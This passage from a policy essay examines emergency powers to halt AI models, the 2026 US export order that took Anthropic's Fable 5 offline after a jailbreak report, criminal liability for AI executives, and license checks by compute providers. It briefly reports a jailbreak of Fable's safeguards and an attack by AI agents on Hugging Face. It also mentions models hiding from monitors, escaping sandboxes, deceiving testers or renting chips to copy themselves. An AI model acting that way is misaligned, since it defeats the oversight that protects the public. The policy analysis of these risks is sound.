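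Article 93 of the EU AI Act focuses instead on the availability of models on the market. The European Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Where necessary and appropriate, it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall is meant to end use by customers who already have the model. The maximum fine for refusing is the same as for other breaches.

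Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, Article 93 doesn't require an incident, but it sets no timetable for urgent cases. The AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue, and if the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. This process suits a model with weak safeguards better than one that is attacking a company's servers. Because restriction, withdrawal and recall concern a product on the market, they would not stop a training run.

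### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government has forced a frontier model offline only once, and it used none of these powers to do so. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against helping hackers. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

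On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, or jailbroken it. At least five other companies also called. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so a purely commercial motive is hard to believe. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. By the company's account, they called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes, without explaining the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

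The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a license before exporting the models to any destination or providing them to any foreign person, according to the text in News Times (2026). It did not ban the models. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. The letter therefore covered a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, including one who worked for Anthropic, but not an American working in the same office.

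Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Lutnick may have intended this. According to a reporter's post copied on the aggregator Backlist, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the company could not keep the model available under these terms, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point."

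The government said it issued the order because military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. In its letter, it also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the report seriously and fixing or pausing the model itself.

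Anthropic complied but disputed the evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that it had received only a verbal account of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration the company reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and all of them could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic showed the report, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion.

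These tests weaken the government's case considerably, although Anthropic ran them itself. The better argument for the order is that Fable had the same abilities as Mythos behind its safeguards, and someone who found one small gap in those safeguards might soon find a larger one. An administration official told Axios that weaker models did not raise the same concern. Anthropic answered that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and that probably no developer can prevent every narrow one. If a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the government could recall almost any model.

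On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable. The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30 and Anthropic restored access on July 1, so some accounts say the episode ended in June and others say July. The public had no access to Fable for about 19 days.

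In that time Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique described in Amazon's report. The classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research.

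### Licensing without a statute

Lawyers doubted that export law allowed the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that customers normally use Anthropic's models remotely and never receive the weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote access to software is not an export. A bill now in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't yet have that power. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to justify a worldwide license requirement.

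A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew it within three weeks, so a court may never decide whether it was lawful. The government could use the same method again with its legality still uncertain.

The order had little formal process behind it, as well as a weak legal basis. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that it had no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licenses, but they don't have to approve a letter telling a company that it needs a license. Kessler insisted that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risk and not on a phone call. Bullock takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but objects that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes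 and gave the company no due process.

The order soon affected other companies. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July. The June 2 executive order behind the voluntary testing program had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. In early August the administration reportedly completed the program's rules but did not publish them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal".

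Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, concludes that the United States has mandatory licensing but doesn't acknowledge it. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser whom Kahn quotes, complains that the requirements are secret, change constantly, and fall hardest on companies the administration dislikes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that even the administration doesn't seem to know what a developer must do to win approval. Without a written standard, developers can't design models to meet the requirements.

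Favoritism is a reasonable worry here. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. That doesn't prove the June order was retaliation, and the Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepts that another administration might have done the same. But without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the officials could show whether the government would have treated a friendlier company differently.

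The AI Kill Switch Act would not have applied to the Fable episode, although Lieu's office cites the episode as a reason for the bill and complains that the government had to use an export law "awkwardly". The Secretary of Homeland Security could have issued an order only after a covered incident. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, which is misuse by a person, and Fable had not resisted a shutdown, killed anyone, hidden from a monitor or pursued its own goal. An administration that wanted Fable offline would still have had to use export controls.

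### How much evidence is enough

The existing and proposed powers demand very different things of the government.

| Power | What the government must find | What it can stop | Time limit on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Use of the model; training only in part | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Supply of a model on the market | None |
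| June 2026 export order | Unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, and a technology essential to national security | Access by foreign nationals, and so in practice all access | "Until further notice" |

The standard of evidence for an emergency order can be so strict that officials can't act on a growing danger until someone is hurt, or so loose that they can remove a product used by millions of people after one alarming phone call. A law could avoid this choice by requiring stronger evidence for longer orders. A credible report from a competent tester might justify a pause of two or three days, while a longer pause would require written findings that the company can see and answer.

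The findings should include a comparison with other available models. Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has four criteria, the first of which is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools. The others are how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill an attacker needs, and how easily someone could learn the technique. These are sensible criteria, though developers shouldn't write the standard for shutting down their own products. Government testers could have run the prompts from Amazon's report on a few rival models, probably within a day. If the rivals had given the same answers, taking Fable offline would have protected very little.

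### Speed and expiry

Developers can turn off a hosted model quickly. Anthropic took less than five hours after receiving the letter, and probably spent some of that time deciding what it meant. At Hugging Face, the delay was in detecting the intrusion. The agents went from exposed credentials to administrator-level access in about two days, and OpenAI's alarm came a week after that. The AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day reporting deadline is far too long for an emergency power. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would be better, but an attack in progress should be reported by phone the same day.

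The bill's greater weakness is that its orders can last indefinitely. The Secretary doesn't have to set an end date, say what the company must fix, or review the order later. The report to Congress has no deadline either. A company can ask for reconsideration only in the first 48 hours, before it is likely to have fixed anything, and the bill creates no procedure for showing later that the model is safe.

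A shutdown as long as Fable's would cost the hypothetical developer earning $27 million a day about $520 million in sales, and the bill provides no compensation if the order was a mistake. A company losing that much has a strong incentive to agree to whatever officials ask. Anthropic's promises to the government may all be good ideas, but it made some of them while its best products were offline, and no published rule limited what officials could ask for in return.

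An order could instead lapse after 14 days unless the Secretary renewed it with new written findings. The first order would list the faults the company must correct, and government testers would have a fixed time to check the repair. The Center for American Progress similarly wants any power to restrict models to be temporary, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the President. With a short limit, a dangerous model could return because the testers ran out of time. Renewal should therefore be easier when the company has not fixed the fault than when it has.

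### Users who depend on the model

Fable had been public for only three days when the order made it unavailable, so the damage was far smaller than it would have been after a year on the market. Anthropic's older models also kept working. Even so, companies had to find every internal tool and customer-facing service that used Fable, including software that switched automatically to the newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned them to check their contracts and industry rules before moving the work to a substitute.

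An American emergency order can take a model away from American cybersecurity defenders while attackers continue to use foreign or downloadable models. More than 100 cybersecurity and technology policy experts signed a letter describing Fable and Mythos as essential for finding and repairing security flaws. Hugging Face's defenders had a similar problem during the July attack, when a leading lab's model blocked their work because of its safeguards. They used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead, according to Fortune (2026).

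Narrower orders would reduce this harm. In June, the government could have ordered Anthropic to disable Fable's cybersecurity functions, or to send all security-related requests to an older model, and left the rest of the service running. The company's new safeguard similarly passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The AI Kill Switch Act calls for the Secretary to consider such measures when writing the rules, but requiring a written explanation for any full shutdown ordered without first trying a narrower measure would be safer.

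Officials can also restore access for critical users first, as Lutnick did with Mythos 5 on June 26. This keeps power companies and banks protected, but it lets the government favor some customers over others. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and withholds it from the other. If Congress defined categories of essential users in law in advance, such as hospitals, utilities and emergency services, officials would have much less room to favor their allies.

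## Criminal liability for executives and companies

If a company is fined for defying an emergency order, its shareholders bear most of the cost. The executive who made the decision may keep their job, their shares and any bonus for releasing a model early. Criminal law allows courts to punish that executive personally, including with prison. Courts can also punish the company, because under US federal law a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for its benefit.

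Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in a civil suit, and they usually must also prove what the defendant knew or intended. An offence that requires less proof of knowledge covers more executives, but it also increases the risk of punishing someone who did nothing blameworthy.

| Offence | Possible defendants | What prosecutors must prove | Example and longest prison term |
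|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to the regulator | Whoever made or ordered the false statement | The statement was false and important, and the defendant knew it was false | Existing federal false-statement law: 5 years |
| Training or releasing without permission | The company and the people who ordered the work | The activity needed permission and had none; usually also that the defendant knew the key facts | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill): 20 years |
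| Defying an order to stop | Anyone the order binds, and anyone who directs a violation | The defendant knew of the order and deliberately disobeyed it | FRONTIER Act (bill): 10 years |
| Recklessly causing a disaster | The people who took the decision | The defendant knew of a serious risk, took it without justification and caused the harm | British law on bank failures: 7 years |
| Failing to prevent a subordinate's breach | Senior officers | The officer had the authority to prevent or correct the breach and didn't | US food and drug law: 1 year for a first offence |

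### Lying to the regulator

Federal law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly and willfully to a federal agency about something that could affect its decision. If an executive reported that a model had failed to help with biological weapons when the tests showed the opposite, prosecutors could charge the executive and any manager who ordered staff to change the results. An executive who honestly relied on a bad test would not be guilty.

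General criminal law applies even where an AI bill provides only for fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill on transparency and audits, a large developer that files false registration details would owe $10,000 a day. Someone who deliberately lied in the same filing could also go to prison under the general law.

The framework that Anthropic published in June would require each developer to name the corporate officer primarily accountable for its safety framework and to certify every year that it complies. It proposes only civil penalties for misrepresentation, but a false certificate filed with a federal agency could still be a crime. The framework doesn't require the named officer to sign the certificate, though a signature would make it harder for executives to blame one another. Since 2002, the chief executives and chief financial officers of American public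 companies have had to sign their financial reports, and they risk up to 20 years in prison for willfully certifying a false one.

States need their own offences to punish lies to state agencies, because the federal law doesn't generally cover them. Early versions of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. Critics warned that founders could go to prison for misjudging their models. Supporters replied that perjury requires a knowing lie. In August 2024 legislators replaced the perjury provision with civil penalties. The New York State Assembly's *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025), bill A. 3356, would require developers to apply for licenses under oath, so a deliberate lie could be perjury under the state's ordinary criminal law.

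Hiding an incident can also be a crime. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation by concealing a data breach. The judge sentenced him to probation.

### Training or releasing without permission

Under a licensing regime, operating without a permit is fairly easy to prove, because a developer either has one or doesn't. The Center for AI Policy's (2024) model bill includes civil and criminal liability for failing to comply. On its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* page, the center links the bill to part of the Gladstone AI action plan, which the State Department commissioned. That plan also proposed criminal liability, and suggested that the government consider jail for people who publish the weights of powerful models.

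The harshest recent proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026. The bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so a President could prolong it and its criminal penalties indefinitely by leaving the department understaffed. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

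Under the bill that Sanders and Casar summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who attempt to violate or circumvent the pause or the permanent ban on superintelligence would face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

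A developer can tell whether the pause applies by counting its training operations. The superintelligence ban is much less clear. It covers a system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale qualify, and a defense lawyer could name many tasks at which those models fail. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids.

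Three weeks before Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the bill, his office described a ban that also covered systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Under the later summary, the new department would instead supervise the removal of these abilities. The change is sensible because a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after training should be able to report and fix it without confessing to a crime.

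Companies that break the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, shows what can happen to a convicted company. A jury found it guilty of obstruction of justice in 2002, and it gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost no employees left. Dissolving an AI company would also leave the government to deal with its model weights and with the hospitals and banks that still needed its service.

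### Defying an order to stop

An order that names the company and the model removes most of the uncertainty about what is illegal. Two federal bills include prison terms for disobeying such an order.

The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which five U.S. senators introduced in December 2024, would have let a Commerce Department official prohibit the release of a model after a review of up to 90 days. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. Other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. But the review would have started only after the developer notified the official. A developer that released a model without giving notice would have risked the fines but not the prison term, because there would have been no prohibition to violate. The bill expired with that Congress.

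The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power, separate from the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, to suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines this as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making new findings.

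Violating an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. A person who willfully violated one, or willfully directed, induced or procured a violation, could also receive up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. "Willfully" generally means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, so the offence would not cover an engineer who had never heard of the order. It could cover a chief executive who told engineers to continue a training run despite the order, and perhaps a director or investor who pressured the chief executive to do so.

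A suspension order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This prevents a company from evading the order by renaming the model, but it makes the crime less clearly defined. A researcher may not know how much of a training dataset came from the suspended model, or how much counts as "substantial". Requiring willfulness protects researchers who make honest mistakes.

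The bill is harder on an executive who thinks the order itself is wrong. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The bill also appears to stop defendants from arguing at their own trial that a final order was invalid, because they would have to challenge it separately in the federal district court in Washington. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). These restrictions seem justified for an emergency order, because delay could defeat its purpose, but they make the order's short time limit more important.

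### Export controls are already criminal law

Under existing law, AI executives who willfully violate US export controls face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models relied on those controls, so an executive who deliberately kept the models available to foreign users would have risked prosecution.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter stating that an activity needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally needs. The letter also helps prosecutors, because a company that has received one can hardly claim that it did not know the rule.

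Some rules apply to individuals as well as companies. Americans need a license to "support" certain foreign weapons programs or military intelligence operations, which includes doing any work they know may help. But export rules generally don't cover software that its developer has made freely available to the public. LawAI expects free-speech challenges to limits on publishing AI models, though it thinks the government's case may be stronger for weights, which people cannot read.

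An executive accused of a violation could argue that the letter was unlawful, and the Commerce Department's earlier opinions that remote access is not an export would support that defense. But few executives would want to risk up to 20 years in prison to test it, so a letter may be just as effective when its legality is doubtful.

The FRONTIER Act would close part of this route. Emergency orders under the Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Other orders based substantially on that risk would be unenforceable. An administration might still issue an export order and give a different reason, such as the danger of foreign military use.

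### Recklessly causing a disaster

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes making developers of highly autonomous, general and capable AI liable for any harm it causes, even if they were careful. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

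Britain created a comparable offence for bankers after the 2008 financial crisis. It applies to a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail, if the manager knew of that risk and acted far below the standard reasonably expected. The law took effect in 2016, and prosecutors do not appear to have used it.

An AI case would be at least as difficult. Suppose a laboratory's tests suggest a 1% chance that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. The chief executive releases it with safeguards, and a terrorist later gets around them. The prosecutor would have to prove, despite disagreement among experts, that the release was unjustified when the executive approved it and that the terrorist would have failed without the model.

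The offence could also discourage testing, because test results can be evidence that executives knew about a risk, and executives whose laboratory avoided the test can plead ignorance. Criminalising gross negligence would cover some executives who chose not to test, but a jury would then have to decide how much testing is enough in a field with no settled standard.

### Answering for a subordinate's breach

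American food and drug law goes further by punishing executives who may not have known about a violation. The leading case, *United States v. Park* (1975), concerned John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in an Acme warehouse in Baltimore and warned the company, but found more when they returned. Park testified that he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him, the judge fined him $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

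Under the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, prosecutors must show that an executive had the authority to prevent or promptly correct a violation and failed to do so. They don't have to show that the executive took part in it or knew about it. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defense.

Applied to AI, the doctrine would cover communication failures inside a laboratory. For example, OpenAI's leaders did not understand, before the Hugging Face attack, how much the company's agents were communicating. If Congress had made poor containment an offense of this type, their ignorance alone would not have been a defense. Under the FRONTIER Act's willfulness standard, however, they would not have committed a crime.

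Courts have been uneasy about sending executives to prison on this basis. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, but two of the three judges thought the law required at least negligence. A long sentence for a breach the executive knew nothing about would be hard to defend.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes criminal liability more narrowly. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require an online platform to name a senior manager responsible for answering a demand for information. If the company commits an offence by ignoring the demand or giving false answers, the manager is also guilty unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The company also commits an offence if it disobeys certain Ofcom decisions on child safety without a reasonable excuse. A senior officer is also guilty if they consented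 to that offence, knowingly allowed it or neglected their duties. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

Under the Online Safety Act, running an unsafe platform can lead to criminal liability only after Ofcom has told the company what to do. An AI law could follow this approach by combining Anthropic's named officer with an offence of failing to answer the regulator.

### How often prosecutors use these laws

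Prosecutors rarely charge senior executives, even after serious corporate wrongdoing. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which federal prosecutors deferred or dropped charges against a company. Prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of these cases, and many of those charged were not senior. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, American prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him of deceiving the aviation regulator.

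Regulators often choose fines even when they could seek prosecution. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its demands for information. The threat of prison is also weaker when executives live abroad and their own government won't extradite them.

There is some evidence that personal liability makes managers more careful. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when bankers could lose personal wealth if their bank failed. New marriage laws protected a wife's property from creditors, but only if the couple married after the laws passed. Banks whose managers had this protection borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The comparison is good because otherwise similar bankers could face different losses depending on when they married. But these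 bankers faced a fairly likely loss of money, rather than prison or a remote risk of loss.

Modern evidence is weaker. Britain gave senior bankers clearer personal responsibilities in 2016, backed mostly by fines and professional bans. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on behavior, though they had an incentive to tell their regulator so. Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues' 2016 review of research on corporate crime found the clearest results where authorities combined methods such as inspections, education and punishment.

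Research on ordinary crime also suggests that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. A 20-year maximum sentence for secret training may therefore deter less than a two-year maximum with inspectors who can find the training run.

### What to make a crime

The best argument for criminal liability is that it reaches people whom a corporate fine does not. A founder worth billions may hardly notice a fine, and the company or its insurer may pay it, but nobody else can serve the founder's prison sentence. Personal risk also gives lower-level managers a reason to refuse illegal instructions.

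Opponents worry most about vague safety duties. A rule to take "reasonable care" is a poor basis for prison when experts disagree about which precautions work, though it can work in a civil case, where a court can decide afterwards what the company should have done and order it to pay. Executives facing prison might refuse to approve useful releases, or hand dangerous decisions to junior staff to keep their own names out of the records.

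Criminal penalties can also encourage people to hide mistakes. In 2001 Denmark promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported their own errors. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. AI regulators need the same kind of information about models that escape their sandboxes or deceive their testers, and engineers won't volunteer it if they expect prosecutors to use it against them.

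Researchers might also move to countries with milder laws. This seems a real danger if ordinary research mistakes could lead to prison, but a much smaller one if only deliberate lies and disobedience could. Some employees would welcome even harsh rules. Cappelletti reports that an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer publicly supported the Sanders–Casar bill, but two supporters are weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

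The usual reply to these objections is to limit criminal liability to clear and deliberate acts, such as lying to the regulator, destroying evidence, training without a required license, and defying a halt order. An engineer is unlikely to commit any of these by accident. The law could also prevent a prompt incident report from being used against the person who made it, while keeping it a crime to conceal an incident.

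Under these rules, a careless executive who told the truth and obeyed every order would commit no crime, even if the company's model was dangerous. The regulator could fine the company or refuse it a license, but the executive could move to another laboratory. New York State Assembly bill A. 3356 includes a penalty between a corporate fine and prison. If developers knew that their system probably needed registration and willfully failed to register it, the state could bar the people involved from obtaining a license later. A similar ban for gross carelessness would keep an executive from running another licensed developer without requiring the regulator to prove a crime.

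## Making compute providers and chips check for a license

A prison term for unlicensed training deters only people who expect to be caught. The company that rents out the chips is well placed to notice a training run, because it allocates the machines, connects them and bills for them. Several proposals would therefore make compute providers identify their largest customers, and a licensing regime could also require them to turn away anyone without a license. A more ambitious idea is to build the license check into the chips.

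### Why cloud companies are a natural checkpoint

A developer can copy its code and data to another country in an afternoon, but it can't easily hide tens of thousands of chips. Very few companies supply them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes them with machines from suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) reports that high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Rules for these chips would not affect phones, laptops or ordinary servers.

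*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that compute providers could play: protecting models from theft, recording who uses how much computing, verifying what customers say about themselves, and cutting off those who break the rules. Governments already give similar duties to airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and to banks, which report suspicious payments.

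Renting out computing power also allows finer control than selling chips. A seller can't take back an exported chip or limit what the buyer does with it, whereas a cloud provider knows how much computing each customer has used and can stop the service at any time. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, consider this the main advantage of checks on cloud customers over controls on chip sales.

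Microsoft, Amazon and Google, three of the largest compute providers, also build models or own stakes in companies that do, so a license check could show them what a rival plans to train and when. Heim and colleagues expect only a limited effect on competition because the checks would cover only very large jobs. That seems too optimistic, since those are the jobs the providers' rivals run. The regulator could reduce the problem by keeping the training plan to itself and telling the provider only whether the license covers the order.

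### What a large training run looks like to a provider

An H100, the Nvidia chip that many developers have used for training, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, and 4 × 10^14 is a realistic average. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then takes this many chip-hours:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million

To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 29,000 chips running continuously. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, including cooling. The table shows how the order shrinks at lower thresholds, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

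| Training computation | Chip-hours | Chips needed for 100 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 29,000 | $139 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 2,900 | $14 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 690,000 | 290 | $1.4 million |

Chips are scarce, so customers have to reserve them in advance for the largest of these orders. Egan and Heim note that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve negotiations with a sales team. Training also works best on one large group of closely connected chips, which makes the order more conspicuous.

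The law should count operations rather than chips or hours, because chips keep improving. On a chip three times as fast, the same run of 10^26 operations takes only 23 million chip-hours.

### The duty, step by step

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would first identify the customer by collecting proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers. It would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning people who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25% of it. It would then check all this information against government registries. A customer that planned to rent the computing out to others would have to give details of its own customers. These checks should expose many shell companies. Egan and Heim add that an AI system that tried to rent chips to copy itself would fail the requirement that every customer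 be a real legal entity.

Next, the provider estimates the size of the job, which the contract often states. If the customer buys more computing as it goes, the provider can multiply the chip-hours in its billing records by the chips' speed. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would come on days 50 and 80 of the run described above. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use far less computing than a frontier developer.

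The provider must also judge whether the customer is training a model or running one. It normally can't read the customer's code or data, but it knows how many chips the customer ordered and how they are connected. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably recognize large training runs from such information. Providers could not tell which data the customer used or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

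Above the threshold, the provider asks for a license number. Because the number alone proves little, the provider sends it to the regulator with the customer's name and the size and location of the job, and the regulator confirms whether the license covers that job. Heim and colleagues list license checks among the things providers could do, but lawmakers would still have to decide what happens if the regulator doesn't answer. American gun dealers can generally complete a sale if a federal background check has produced no answer after three business days. An AI training job should wait for the answer, because developers plan runs of this size months ahead and a few days' delay does them little harm.

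If the license doesn't cover a job, the provider refuses the job. The provider reports other warning signs to the government, which can investigate before anyone loses service. Egan and Heim's examples include unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, and a request for much more computing power than current leading models need. If providers had to refuse every such customer, they would turn away legitimate startups.

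The provider keeps records of what it supplied, what it refused and why. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required providers to keep these records for seven years. Longer retention is better because a model may cause harm years after its training, and investigators will want to know who trained it.

When the regulator revokes a license, it notifies every provider that serves the developer, and each provider cuts off the computing that the order covers. The order has to state whether it covers only training or also running models for the public, since both may happen in the same building. The provider also needs protection from lawsuits if it obeys an order that a court later overturns.

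Providers will do this work carefully only if they expect the regulator to check. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. A similar scheme for cloud computing should cost far less, because providers would check a small number of very large customers instead of millions of account holders.

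### What became of the American proposals

Egan and Heim published their plan in October 2023. At the end of that month, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required providers to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report it within 15 days.

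The rule did not cover American customers or involve a license. The department had not completed it when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The identity checks are also based on an order Trump signed in 2021, so the department could still finish them, but it does not appear to have done so.

SB 1047 would have covered American customers too. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer that bought enough computing to train a covered model, ask about the customer's business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. Operators would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. The bill did not create a license, so operators would not have had to check for one.

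The bill defined a computing cluster as connected machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100 chips at the precision developers commonly use for training. The 29,000 chips in the example might not have counted as a cluster, even though they can complete a 10^26 run in 100 days. ControlAI's proposed compute license starts at a thousandth of the bill's threshold. After the veto, California passed SB 53, which imposes no duties on cluster operators.

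The Center for AI Policy's model bill, which remained an advocacy draft, would have required hardware permits. It would also have required people to report transactions in high-performance AI chips so that the new agency could keep a register of who held them.

The Remote Access Security Act has advanced further in Congress than any other such proposal. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but they generally allow a Chinese company to rent the same chips in a data center elsewhere, such as Malaysia. The bill would let the Commerce Department require licenses for this kind of access and punish violations. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill in December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025), and the House passed its bill by 369 votes to 22 on January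 12, 2026 (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate had not voted by the end of July, and the bill does not appear to have become law since.

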